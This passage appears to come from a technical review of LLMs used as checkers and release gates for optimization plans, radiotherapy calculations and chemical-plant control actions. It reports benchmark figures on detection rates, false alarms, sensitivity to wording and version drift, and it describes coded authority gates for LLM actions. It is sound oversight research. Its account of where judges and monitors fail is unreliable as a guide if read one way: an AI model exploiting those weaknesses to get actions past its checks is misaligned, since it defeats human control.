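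| Mamo ComplexLP | 211 | 27.9% | 53.1% | 66.7% | 13.6 points |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 31.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% | 10.5 points |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 4.0 points |

On the fifth benchmark, OptMATH, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 34.3%. On the other four, the solution check accounts for between a seventh and a third of the total gain, and other parts of the system account for the rest. The gain on ComplexOR comes from just two problems. Before writing the model, the LLM identifies the standard type of problem and the constraints that usually go with it, and a separate check compares the finished model with that list. Removing this check lowered accuracy on IndustryOR by 16 points, four times as much as removing the solution check did.

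The solution check probably found more faults than these gains show, because accuracy doesn't improve when the LLM finds a fault but fails to repair it. At a release gate, finding the fault would be enough to hold back the plan.

A separate test on mistakes that LLMs had made in writing models gives detection rates for the solution check:

| Type of mistake | Detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
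| Variables | 95% | 92% |
| Objective | 94% | 97% |
| Constraints | 79% | 80% |
| Figures | 72% | 89% |

The check missed about one in five constraint mistakes (a category that includes missing rules) and more than a quarter of the wrong figures. It still did better on constraint mistakes than the check of the model's structure, which missed 33% of them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the checker on 30 correct models and 270 that they had broken by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. Because nine-tenths of the models were broken, a checker that flagged every model would have had a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 90%. They report a precision of 93% on easy problems, 91% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones, which is very little evidence of whether the checker can tell correct models from broken ones.

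For problems too large to solve quickly, Opt-Verifier runs the model on a small invented data set, such as 10 warehouses and 20 customers, and checks that answer instead. This can reveal a missing constraint, but it doesn't check the real plan. Correct loading code ensures only that the program uses the figures in the file, although Liu and colleagues say it guarantees the real figures. The file itself can be wrong, for example if a staff list includes a nurse who has left.

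### Mutation testing

Zadorojniy and colleagues have LLMs write tests for the optimization model rather than read its answers. They evaluate these tests with *mutation testing*, a software engineering technique, by deliberately introducing small faults and counting how many the tests catch.

Their system starts from the problem description. An LLM first defines the form that a solution should take, then writes tests in code. It also writes an optimization model, and the software regenerates the tests and the model until the model passes. An LLM then makes one small change to the model, such as replacing $x + y \le 8$ with $x + y \le 7$, and the software runs the tests again. If $K$ of $M$ altered models (*mutants*) fail, the score is

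$$\text{mutation coverage} = \frac{K}{M} \times 100\%$$

Good tests need varied data. In the factory, changing the 8 to a 7 lowers the best profit from \$780 to \$720, so a test that checks for \$780 would catch the change. If the profits were \$140 and \$60, the best plan would be five housings with or without the change, so a test would miss it.

On about 100 textbook-style problems, the tests caught 76% of the mutants when o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did all the work, and 69% when GPT-4o wrote the optimization models. Some of the surviving mutants may have been harmless changes. A more serious weakness is that an LLM writes both the tests and the optimization model being tested, so if it misreads a rule the same way twice, the wrong model passes. By the researchers' count, about 90% of the optimization models were correct.

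They also tried the tests on nine models from the other version of their system. The tests rejected both wrong models, one with an inequality in the wrong direction and one that allowed fractions of indivisible items, but also rejected two of the seven correct models. Because only two models were wrong, the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

Unlike Opt-Verifier's solution check, the tests are code, so they return the same verdict every time, and an engineer can read them once and rerun them whenever someone changes the model. But they run on test data, so they can't detect that today's staff list is out of date or that a note makes today's plan unsuitable. A company could run the tests when it changes its planner and use an LLM to check each plan.

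Mutation is also a good way to make test cases for the LLM check. A company could remove one constraint from its own model, solve it with real data and give the resulting plan to the checker. The fault would look like one the planner might produce, unlike a number someone altered by hand. The company would have to leave out cases where the plan is still sound, as with the five housings.

### Checking medical-physics calculations

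The strongest evidence on current models comes from MedPhysBench, the benchmark Nusrat published in October 2026. It covers calculations of the kind that medical physicists check before a treatment, such as the number of *monitor units*, which determines how much radiation the machine delivers. A program invents a clinical case and computes the correct answer in code. It then builds three tasks from the same data:

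- In the *calculation*, the model works out the answer itself.
- In the *worksheet check*, the model sees a colleague's numbered steps and result, and has to decide whether they are correct and name the first wrong step.
- In the *result check*, the model sees only the colleague's final number.

Half of the worksheets and results are correct, and the program plants one error in each of the others. Of the 150 planted errors in the main test, 44 are missing factors, 58 are wrong formulas or quantities, 14 are confused units and 34 are arithmetic slips. Twelve models answered each item once, without tools such as code execution. Ten of them did 600 calculations and 300 checks of each kind, and the two most expensive, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did half as many.

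| Model | Own calculations correct | Worksheet errors caught | Worksheet false alarms | Result errors caught | Result false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
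| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

Most of the errors that the top five models missed in result checks were in a few items where the colleague gave the correct value of a different quantity, such as the monitor units for a whole course of treatment instead of one session. Without those items, each of the five models caught at least 99.3% of the errors. Checking all 1,200 items with GPT-6.1 Sol cost \$5.50, or about half a cent each.

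Many of the planted errors were easy to catch, though: 85% changed the result by at least 5%, and 55% changed it by more than 20%. Nusrat compared the models with a range test that does no calculation and flags any result outside the middle 95% of correct results for that type of problem. It caught 37% of the errors, with 5% false alarms. The five best models did far better, but a company should run a range test in code first and judge the LLM by the errors it catches that the range test misses.

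Small errors were harder for some models to catch. GPT-6 Luna caught 93% of the worksheet errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%. The second figure is imprecise because only 22 errors were that small.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored low on calculations mainly because answers were missing. The provider's safety filter blocked 15 of its 300 calculations as prohibited cyber content, and another 11 responses broke off early. The model was right on 98.5% of the calculations it completed, and the filter blocked none of its checks. When Nusrat resent 23 of the missing calculations, only one produced an answer, so a release gate can't rely on retries to recover blocked calls.

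### False alarms from the weaker models

Six of the other seven models raised more false alarms when they were given only the result. The rate rose from 5.3% to 38.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 4.7% to 24.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Without a worksheet, a model has to calculate the number itself, and if it makes a mistake, it will reject a colleague's correct result.

The proposed corrections fit this explanation. In result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms, GPT-6 Luna 18 and gpt-oss-120b 37, and every one came with a "corrected" value that would have replaced a right number with a wrong one. A release gate should therefore pass the checker's suggested value to a person and never apply it automatically.

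Hiding the worksheet also helped some models catch more errors. It raised gpt-oss-120b's detection rate from 83% to 97%. With the different-quantity items excluded, GPT-6 Luna caught 98.6% of errors when shown only the result and 89.5% when also shown the worksheet. A plausible worksheet can apparently lead a model to accept a wrong answer that it would otherwise have flagged. In worksheet checks, Luna missed 11 of the 44 errors that left out a factor but only three of the 58 that used a wrong formula or quantity. An omission is probably harder to notice because every number on the page can be correct for the formula shown.

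Checking a solver's plan is more like the result check than the worksheet check, because the plan usually comes without steps that a reader could follow. But unlike the results in that check, a large plan is too complex for an LLM to recompute without tools, so the checker would have to test particular properties of the plan instead.

For these result checks, Nusrat estimates that at most 9% of the weaker models' alarms would be real if 1% of results were wrong. Allowing for sampling error raises that limit to 14%. For the five best models, the estimates run from 20% to 100%. The range is wide because a model with no false alarms in 150 correct calculations could still have a true false-alarm rate of 2.4%, which would make only 28% of its alarms real. If 5% of results were wrong, about 57% of Claude Opus 5.5's alarms would be real, compared with 20% if 1% were wrong.

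### One omitted correction

In the main test, one result check contained an error that four of the ten models that saw it failed to flag. Nusrat then built a separate test around this error. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so the dose falls with the square of the distance from the source. In a published example, the machine's calibration gives a dose of 1 centigray (cGy) per monitor unit at 101.5 cm from the source, but the point being treated is only 100 cm away. The dose per monitor unit there is higher by a factor of

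$$\left(\frac{101.5}{100}\right)^2 \approx 1.030$$

The planned dose is 180 cGy. After the other factors, such as the shape of the beam and the depth in the body, the worksheet arrives at 0.5678 cGy per monitor unit. It leaves out the distance correction and gives

$$\frac{180}{0.5678} \approx 317.0 \text{ monitor units, instead of } \frac{180}{0.5678 \times 1.030} \approx 307.7$$

The patient would receive 3% too much radiation. In other cases the excess is as high as 6.5%, depending on the beam's energy. Every figure in the worksheet follows correctly from the formula, but the formula is incomplete, like a solver's model with a missing constraint.

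Nusrat gave six models 20 sets of data for this calculation. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction in all 20 of their own calculations and caught its omission in all 20 worksheets. When they saw only the result, GPT and Gemini again rejected every wrong answer, but Opus accepted six. Opus also flagged six correct results as wrong, and for five of them it proposed a value without the correction. It evidently left out the correction sometimes when recomputing a result it was given, even though it never did so in its own calculations.

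GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. It might work better to have Luna and Opus calculate the value before they see the colleague's result, then compare the two numbers in code. Opus's own calculations were all correct, so this comparison would have caught all 20 omissions with no false alarms.

That would not have helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, which shared the misconception. It omitted the correction in all 20 of its own calculations and accepted 17 of the 20 faulty worksheets. In result checks, it accepted all 20 wrong answers and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones. In some replies, it said that this kind of treatment needs no such correction, which is true for machines calibrated at the treatment distance but not for the machine in these cases. More reasoning helped only a little, raising Sonnet's score on the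 main test's 20 calculations of this type from one correct at its normal setting to six at high effort. The other 14 high-effort calculations all omitted the correction.

The misconception was obvious in those calculations but barely showed in the main test's detection rates. Sonnet caught 99% of errors in both formats, including all 44 omitted factors in worksheets. A checker can therefore have a high average detection rate and still consistently get a rule wrong, and if the planner makes the same mistake, the check won't catch it. A company should test each rule whose violation would have serious consequences with several faulty and several sound cases. It could also put a rule like this one into code.

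The separate test shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do, because Nusrat chose the error after seeing models miss it. The faulty worksheets also lacked the step that computes the correction, which should have made the omission easier to spot.

### Limits of the medical-physics evidence

Each faulty case in MedPhysBench has only one planted error, and every case fits into a short prompt that contains all the necessary data. None of the items is a treatment plan. A real patient's plan contains far more numbers and may have several errors, including some that can be found only by comparing distant parts of the plan. The top five models' rates are therefore good evidence that they can check a well-defined calculation within a plan, but much weaker evidence that they can find every error in a whole plan.

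Human reviewers also miss errors in plans. No practising physicist has worked through the same items under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the best models are better or worse than the second person who normally does the check.

The answer key needed correction because twelve of the answers marked wrong followed the official report on radiation shielding, on two points that the benchmark's questions had misstated or left open. Nusrat found this by reading the report after the tests. When a strong checker's answer differs from a company's own test answer, someone should look at the case before counting it as an error.

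The most important gap for numerical planners is that all the inputs were correct. Nusrat planted no wrong depth or field size in the data, although radiotherapy accidents have involved errors in data that staff entered. In another accident, the planning system applied a distance correction for one type of treatment and staff then applied it again by hand, so every patient who had that treatment received too little radiation. A checker given only the hand calculation could have found each step correct, because catching the mistake required knowing that the planning system had already applied the correction.

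## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

A checker's verdict should depend on the plan, the data and the rules, not on how someone phrased the question. Researchers test this by changing only the wording or layout of a case and counting how many verdicts change. They don't need to know the correct verdict, because if two equivalent questions get opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong.

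Four things can change the verdict on an unchanged plan: the framing of the question, the presentation of the plan and rules, randomness between identical runs, and a new version of the model. To separate wording from randomness, researchers can also repeat the original prompt unchanged:

$$\text{excess changes} = \text{share changed by rewording} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

If rewording changes 9 of 100 verdicts and repetition alone changes 3, the wording accounts for about 6.

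Researchers have mostly run these experiments on chat answers, summaries, essays and single sentences, not on the output of numerical planners. Two studies, one on policy wording and one on layout, used records of AI agents' actions. These records are more like plans because they consist of steps that may break a rule.

### How the question is framed

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent model says yes to one and no to the other. The models judged whether answers were true (1,000 items), whether responses gave real help with a prohibited goal (300), whether texts were toxic (1,000) and whether sentences were grammatical (1,000). The table shows how often some of them contradicted themselves:

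| Model | Truth | Prohibited help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |

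A model that answered yes to everything would contradict itself on every pair, so the smallest models were probably ignoring the negation much of the time. Even GPT-5 contradicted itself on about one pair in 17. These rates include any changes in answers that would have come from simply repeating the same question. The researchers limited those changes by setting the temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

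The LLaMA models leaned towards yes whichever way the question was framed, and OpenAI's models leaned towards no. The Qwen models varied. At a release gate, a model that leans towards yes would wrongly approve some plans if asked "Is this plan compliant?" and raise false alarms if asked "Does this plan break a rule?" A lean towards yes therefore differs from the bias towards approval that Jain and colleagues found. The lean was at most 2.4 percentage points for LLaMA and 1.4 for OpenAI's models, so for large models the contradictions are the bigger concern.

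Opposite questions can also make a consistent model look unstable if the software scores the answers incorrectly. This happened in the first version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for sensitivity to wording. One of its prompts asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, but the scoring treated "yes" as the same verdict in every prompt. A model that answered both wordings correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. Every model appeared to change its verdict at almost the same rate, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew that version and removed the reversed questions.

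A release gate could easily have the same bug. If someone changes the question from "Is this plan compliant?" to "Does this plan break a rule?" and the code still treats "yes" as approval, the gate will release the plans the checker rejects. Having the checker answer "pass" or "fail" avoids this.

The revised benchmark has 880 items, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 models on it, none of them from OpenAI, and subtracted each model's disagreement with itself on identical prompts:

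| Task | Excess changes per 100 items |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two chat responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Models from the same developer tend to behave alike. After the researchers allowed for this, only the first two effects were clearly larger than two points, the smallest size they considered important in practice. Among the models with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable. Its excess changes were 6.2 points on coherence and less than 2 points on each of the other tasks.

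Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average effect fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. This is a reason to use a pass-or-fail verdict in a gate rather than a score out of five. But a pass-or-fail verdict can also hide instability, because a checker whose approval goes from confident to doubtful still returns "pass".

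*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects using five wordings per question. Five models judged dialogues, answers and summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated and averaged 0.40 across the wordings. (Elsewhere the paper reports the second figure as 0.24.) People who followed the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. The models' agreement across wordings was highest, averaging 0.69, when they judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied with it, which is the question most like comparing a plan with its data and rules.

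### How the rules and the plan are presented

In the experiment closest to a policy-compliance check, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*) had models read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether the actions complied with a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, replacing phrases with equivalents (such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions into their own section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite meant the same as the original.

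The four main models were small and inexpensive, and included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes that repetition alone produced. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of any rewrite. When the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the policy's content did affect the verdicts. These figures suggest that a large change in the rules matters far more than rewording, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the models react to real changes and mere rewording with comparable strength.

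Between 18% and 43% of the changes in verdict were on cases that human annotators had found clear. The overall rates of change are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of cases, because half of the cases drawn from the main benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes from the equivalent rewrites, although 31% of its changes were on clear cases.

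A company should therefore treat reorganizing its handbook as a change to the checker, even if no rule changes. If the pipeline searches the handbook for relevant passages, moving exceptions away from their rules creates another risk, because the search may find a rule and miss its exception.

Layout is harder to assess. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a tool that tests LLM judges on altered versions of the same text. It can add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, change its length, or simply repeat it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays and on two sets of responses to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The scores show how often the models gave the expected verdict or grade:

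| Material | Unchanged text, repeated | Three layout changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, graded 1 to 6 | 37.5% | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% | 60.0% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 61.7%, 55.0%, 50.0% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80.0% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrases. The HarmBench results support this, but the FORTRESS results show the opposite. On the essays, the models scored about as low on the unchanged text as on the new layouts, so those low scores are weak evidence about the effect of layout. Each test used only about ten items per model, so one item can change a model's score by ten points.

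In the tool's test on AI agents' records, the researchers changed the content instead of the wording, so the test measures how well models detect rule violations. They edited 16 records to break a rule. Three models caught 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Opus had replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned. A gate that checks only the verdict field would miss such a contradiction.

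### Randomness between identical runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two chat answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model's rate exceeded 20% on eight questions. Both answers to every question were good, so many choices were close. Verdicts should change less often when a plan clearly breaks a rule.

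The 13.6% figure also includes any effect of answer order, in addition to randomness, because Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between runs. A model that always picked the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small differences in how the provider's computers process a request, but answer order could also explain some of them.

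Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of model and question. Each majority came from 20 runs, but repeating a prompt can only average out randomness, not the effect of its wording.

The software around the model can also affect its consistency. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two rates, which is the excess from rewording, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though the verdicts had become less stable. A company should look at both rates as well as the gap, and measure them in the pipeline it will use.

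### A new version of the model

Replacing the model can change which cases pass, even if the prompt stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. If a funder had selected the top 30%, updating Qwen would have changed 37% of the selected proposals, updating Gemma 39%, and updating Mistral Small 59%. Some of that turnover is random because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

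The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it still listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On code reviews, the same version could still distinguish good work from bad.

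Newer versions are not reliably stricter. Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma may have become slightly stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five updates tested changed how severely essays were graded, with no consistent direction. Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), an audit of 20 models reviewing research papers, changing the prompt did not remove the differences between versions. New versions can come often. For example, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

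A model may also change without a new name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o as the evaluator. A strong effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June, though both sets used the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, but it means recording the model's name may not be enough to detect a change.

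### One plan in several wordings

The stock-transfer plan shows how a company might combine these tests. The answers below are what a good checker should give, not experimental results. Suppose the plan sends 35 pallets of chilled food to depot C on a Saturday, when the receiving staff leave at 14:00 and clause 7.2 rules out later deliveries.

| Plan | "Is this plan compliant?" | "List any breach" | "Should this be held?" |
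|---|---|---|---|
| 35 pallets, Saturday 19:00 | No | Clause 7.2 | Yes |
| 35 pallets, Saturday 09:00 | Yes | None | No |
| 350 pallets, Saturday 09:00 | Yes | None | Yes, until someone explains the quantity |

The third plan shows that the questions are not equivalent. It includes ten weeks' supply of chilled food, which breaks no written clause, but the plan should still be held. A checker can call it compliant and also say to hold it without contradicting itself, so only the first two plans are suitable for testing the effect of wording. "List any breach" may also encourage the checker to find one, so the prompt should allow the answer "none".

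The company could then write the arrival time as 19:00 or 7 pm, list depot B or depot C first, and include or leave out the planner's rationale, such as "Evening slot chosen to reduce transport cost". Combined with three questions, these choices make 24 versions of each plan. Running each version of the first two plans five times would take 240 calls and cost a little over a dollar at the half-cent per check that Nusrat paid for GPT-6.1 Sol.

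None of these changes should affect the verdict. Converting pallets to kilograms would be a different test, because the checker would have to calculate. A rationale that says depot C has arranged evening staff would also change the content, since the delivery might then be allowed. If the checker approves the 19:00 delivery only when the remark about transport cost is included, the company should remove the rationale from the prompt.

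The direction of each change matters more than the number of changes. A change from "hold" to "release" on the 19:00 plan is a false approval, while a change from "release" to "hold" on the 09:00 plan wastes only some staff time. A real test would need many plans, because a checker could handle this clause well and another badly.

### Which remedies help

Fixing the prompt prevents accidental changes, especially if the company gives a single version number to the question, handbook text, plan template, model and settings together. The chosen wording may still be poor. Subasic and colleagues found no wording that was best on every dataset, and correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the original prompt and the best one. Testing a reasonable prompt on plans known to be faulty therefore seems better than continuing to look for a perfect prompt.

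Asking the same question in several wordings can reveal doubtful cases. Subasic and colleagues tried accepting a judgment only if more than half of five wordings produced it. On three datasets, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42–0.49 with the original prompt to 0.55–0.63. Part of the gain came from leaving out items with no majority judgment. When the researchers gave those items an average score instead, the correlations were 0.51–0.61. A gate can send plans with no majority judgment to a person. It's unclear how much the different wordings helped, because the researchers didn't compare them with asking the question five times in the same wording.

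Asking the checker a pair of opposite questions applies the same idea with less computation. The gate would release a plan only if the checker says both that the plan complies and that it breaks no rule. If the answers contradict each other, the gate would send the plan to a person. Hwang and colleagues used such pairs to diagnose models, not to decide what to release, so their study doesn't show how many false approvals the pairs would prevent. If the checker has overlooked the receiving hours, it will probably answer both questions wrong, and the gate would then release the plan.

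Repeating a check reduces only the effect of randomness. In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority verdict from three runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 90% of the time, and 11 runs raised this to about 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a gate uses several runs, it is safer to have a person review every plan with a split verdict than to release plans by majority verdict.

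Asking about one criterion at a time makes a verdict easier to trace. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate chat answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The five ratings failed to explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts and around 90% of the variation in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. The models seem to have based their overall verdicts partly on something other than the stated criteria. At a gate, code can calculate the overall verdict from the separate answers instead of leaving it to the model. Scoring the criteria separately changed the raw scores considerably but not the ranking of the systems being compared, so a company that splits up its questions has to set any score thresholds again.

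After a model update, the company should rerun a fixed set of faulty and sound plans before using the new version for any decisions. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on cases of known quality. If nearly all the scores are the same, the company should not use the new version. If the ranking has changed more than it does between repeated runs, the company should rescore its cases. If the scores have only moved up or down together, it can adjust the threshold. Two hundred calls could reveal a collapse like Mistral's, but that is too few to establish a miss rate below 1%.

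The fixed set is also useful between updates. If the share of flagged plans suddenly doubles, either the planner or the checker may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for telling which one changed in systems that an LLM scores. A simpler test is to run the checker on the fixed set again. If the verdicts differ from the earlier ones by more than they normally vary between repeated runs, the checker is at least part of the cause.

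### Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model can get the top score for stability and be wrong on every item, because the score doesn't depend on the correct answers. For example, a checker that approves every plan is perfectly stable because its verdict never changes.

Real models can be both highly consistent and strongly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on choosing between two chat answers. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points away. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed either bias.

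With plans, a stable error is more likely to come from a wrong belief, like Claude Sonnet 5.5's about the distance correction, or from wrong data, like an out-of-date staff list. Rewording the question is unlikely to reveal either, so the company has to compare the verdicts with independent data or with plans whose faults it already knows.

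## Trials in simulated operation

Researchers can use simulations to measure the consequences of a checker's mistakes, which experiments that only score verdicts as right or wrong leave out. Rejecting a good roster loses somebody an hour, but rejecting the order to start a spare pump while a chemical plant is running short of feed may shut down the plant. In these trials, researchers carry out the approved actions in a simulated plant or on a simulated road, withhold the rejected ones, and see what happens.

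### A chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios

In the most detailed trial, reported in *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eight automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their target values, or *setpoints*. Eleven protective interlocks override other commands when a reading crosses a limit, and six of them stop the plant.

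Each of the 20 scenarios has one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a restricted vent or a pressure sensor that reads too low. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The total loss compared with fault-free operation was about \$399,000, but \$360,000 of that was a fixed charge of \$20,000 per stop, so the loss mostly reflects the number of stops.

When monitoring software detects a fault, an LLM receives the readings, the likely causes and the relevant equipment, and proposes up to three commands. It can start a spare pump, for example, or change the feed rate or a setpoint. Code rejects commands that the plant's interface would not accept. One of five arrangements then decides whether the rest go ahead:

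- no validation, so the first executable proposal goes ahead
- an LLM judge, which is a second call to the same model
- a simulator, which tries the action on a copy of the plant
- the ADMIT rules, a series of coded tests of the evidence and authority behind the action
- the ADMIT rules followed by a simulation

After a rejection, the LLM receives the reason and can propose something else, up to four proposals in all. If the judge or the ADMIT rules accept none of them, the plant gets no new command. Doing nothing led to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios, so rejecting every proposal can do as much damage as letting a bad one through. A delivery plan, by contrast, can usually be held overnight safely.

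### How each arrangement decides

The LLM judge receives the proposal along with the plant's readings, the diagnosis and the command limits. It is instructed to check whether the action addresses the suspected fault, moves the controls in the right direction, keeps the plant away from its protective limits and is proportionate. It does not calculate how the plant will behave.

The simulator copies the plant's current state and runs it forward for 30 minutes, once with the proposed action and once without. It accepts an action outright if the alarms and other signs of trouble clear for at least two minutes, with no limit crossed and no serious new alarm. If no proposal passes, it ranks them, putting actions that avoid a stop first, then those that delay it longest, then those that leave the fewest problems unresolved. The best one goes ahead only if it beats doing nothing. In one set of runs,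 the simulator accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, and the rest relied on revised proposals or this ranking. An optimizer already compares alternatives in a similar way, so a simulator placed after one would probably add less.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe the ADMIT rules. The LLM has to submit a record with each action, and code tests the record at a series of gates:

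| Gate | What code checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers only to things that exist |
| T1 | The cited evidence is in a trusted log of readings and alarms |
| T2 | The record names the relevant hazard |
| T3 | The action is within the LLM's authority, suits the plant's current state and follows the written procedure |
| T4 | A 30-minute simulation predicts no unacceptable result |

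The LLM's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence at T1. An action that fails one gate is ineligible, however well it does at the others. The LLM may have authority only to advise, to propose actions for human approval, or to act within fixed limits. That authority can shrink during an emergency, but the LLM can't expand it by asking. Requesting verification and handing the problem to a person are valid actions. Misra and colleagues say that a pass shows only that one record met one version of one plant's rules.

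T4 uses a safety margin. For a reading $s$ with normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and upper limit $L$, the margin is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}}$$

so it is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The gate takes the lowest margin of any reading during the simulation. It rejects an action that crosses a limit or that lowers this minimum by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. The column's pressure, for example, is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35. Suppose it would peak at 1.14 bar without the action, a margin of 0.6. An action that raised the peak to 1.20 bar would pass with a margin of 0.43, but one that raised it to 1.22 would fail with 0.37.

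The two uses of simulation can lead to opposite decisions about the same action. If the plant will stop in 10 minutes and an action would delay the stop to 25 minutes, T4 rejects the action because the plant still crosses a limit. The stand-alone simulator may carry it out, which gives the operators another 15 minutes.

### What happened to the plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a new decision every five minutes for as long as the fault persisted. In a second protocol, the LLM made one decision per fault and another only after a serious new alarm or pump failure. They used that protocol with GPT-5 nano and three small open-weight models. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

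| Model | No validation | LLM judge | Simulator | ADMIT rules | ADMIT rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
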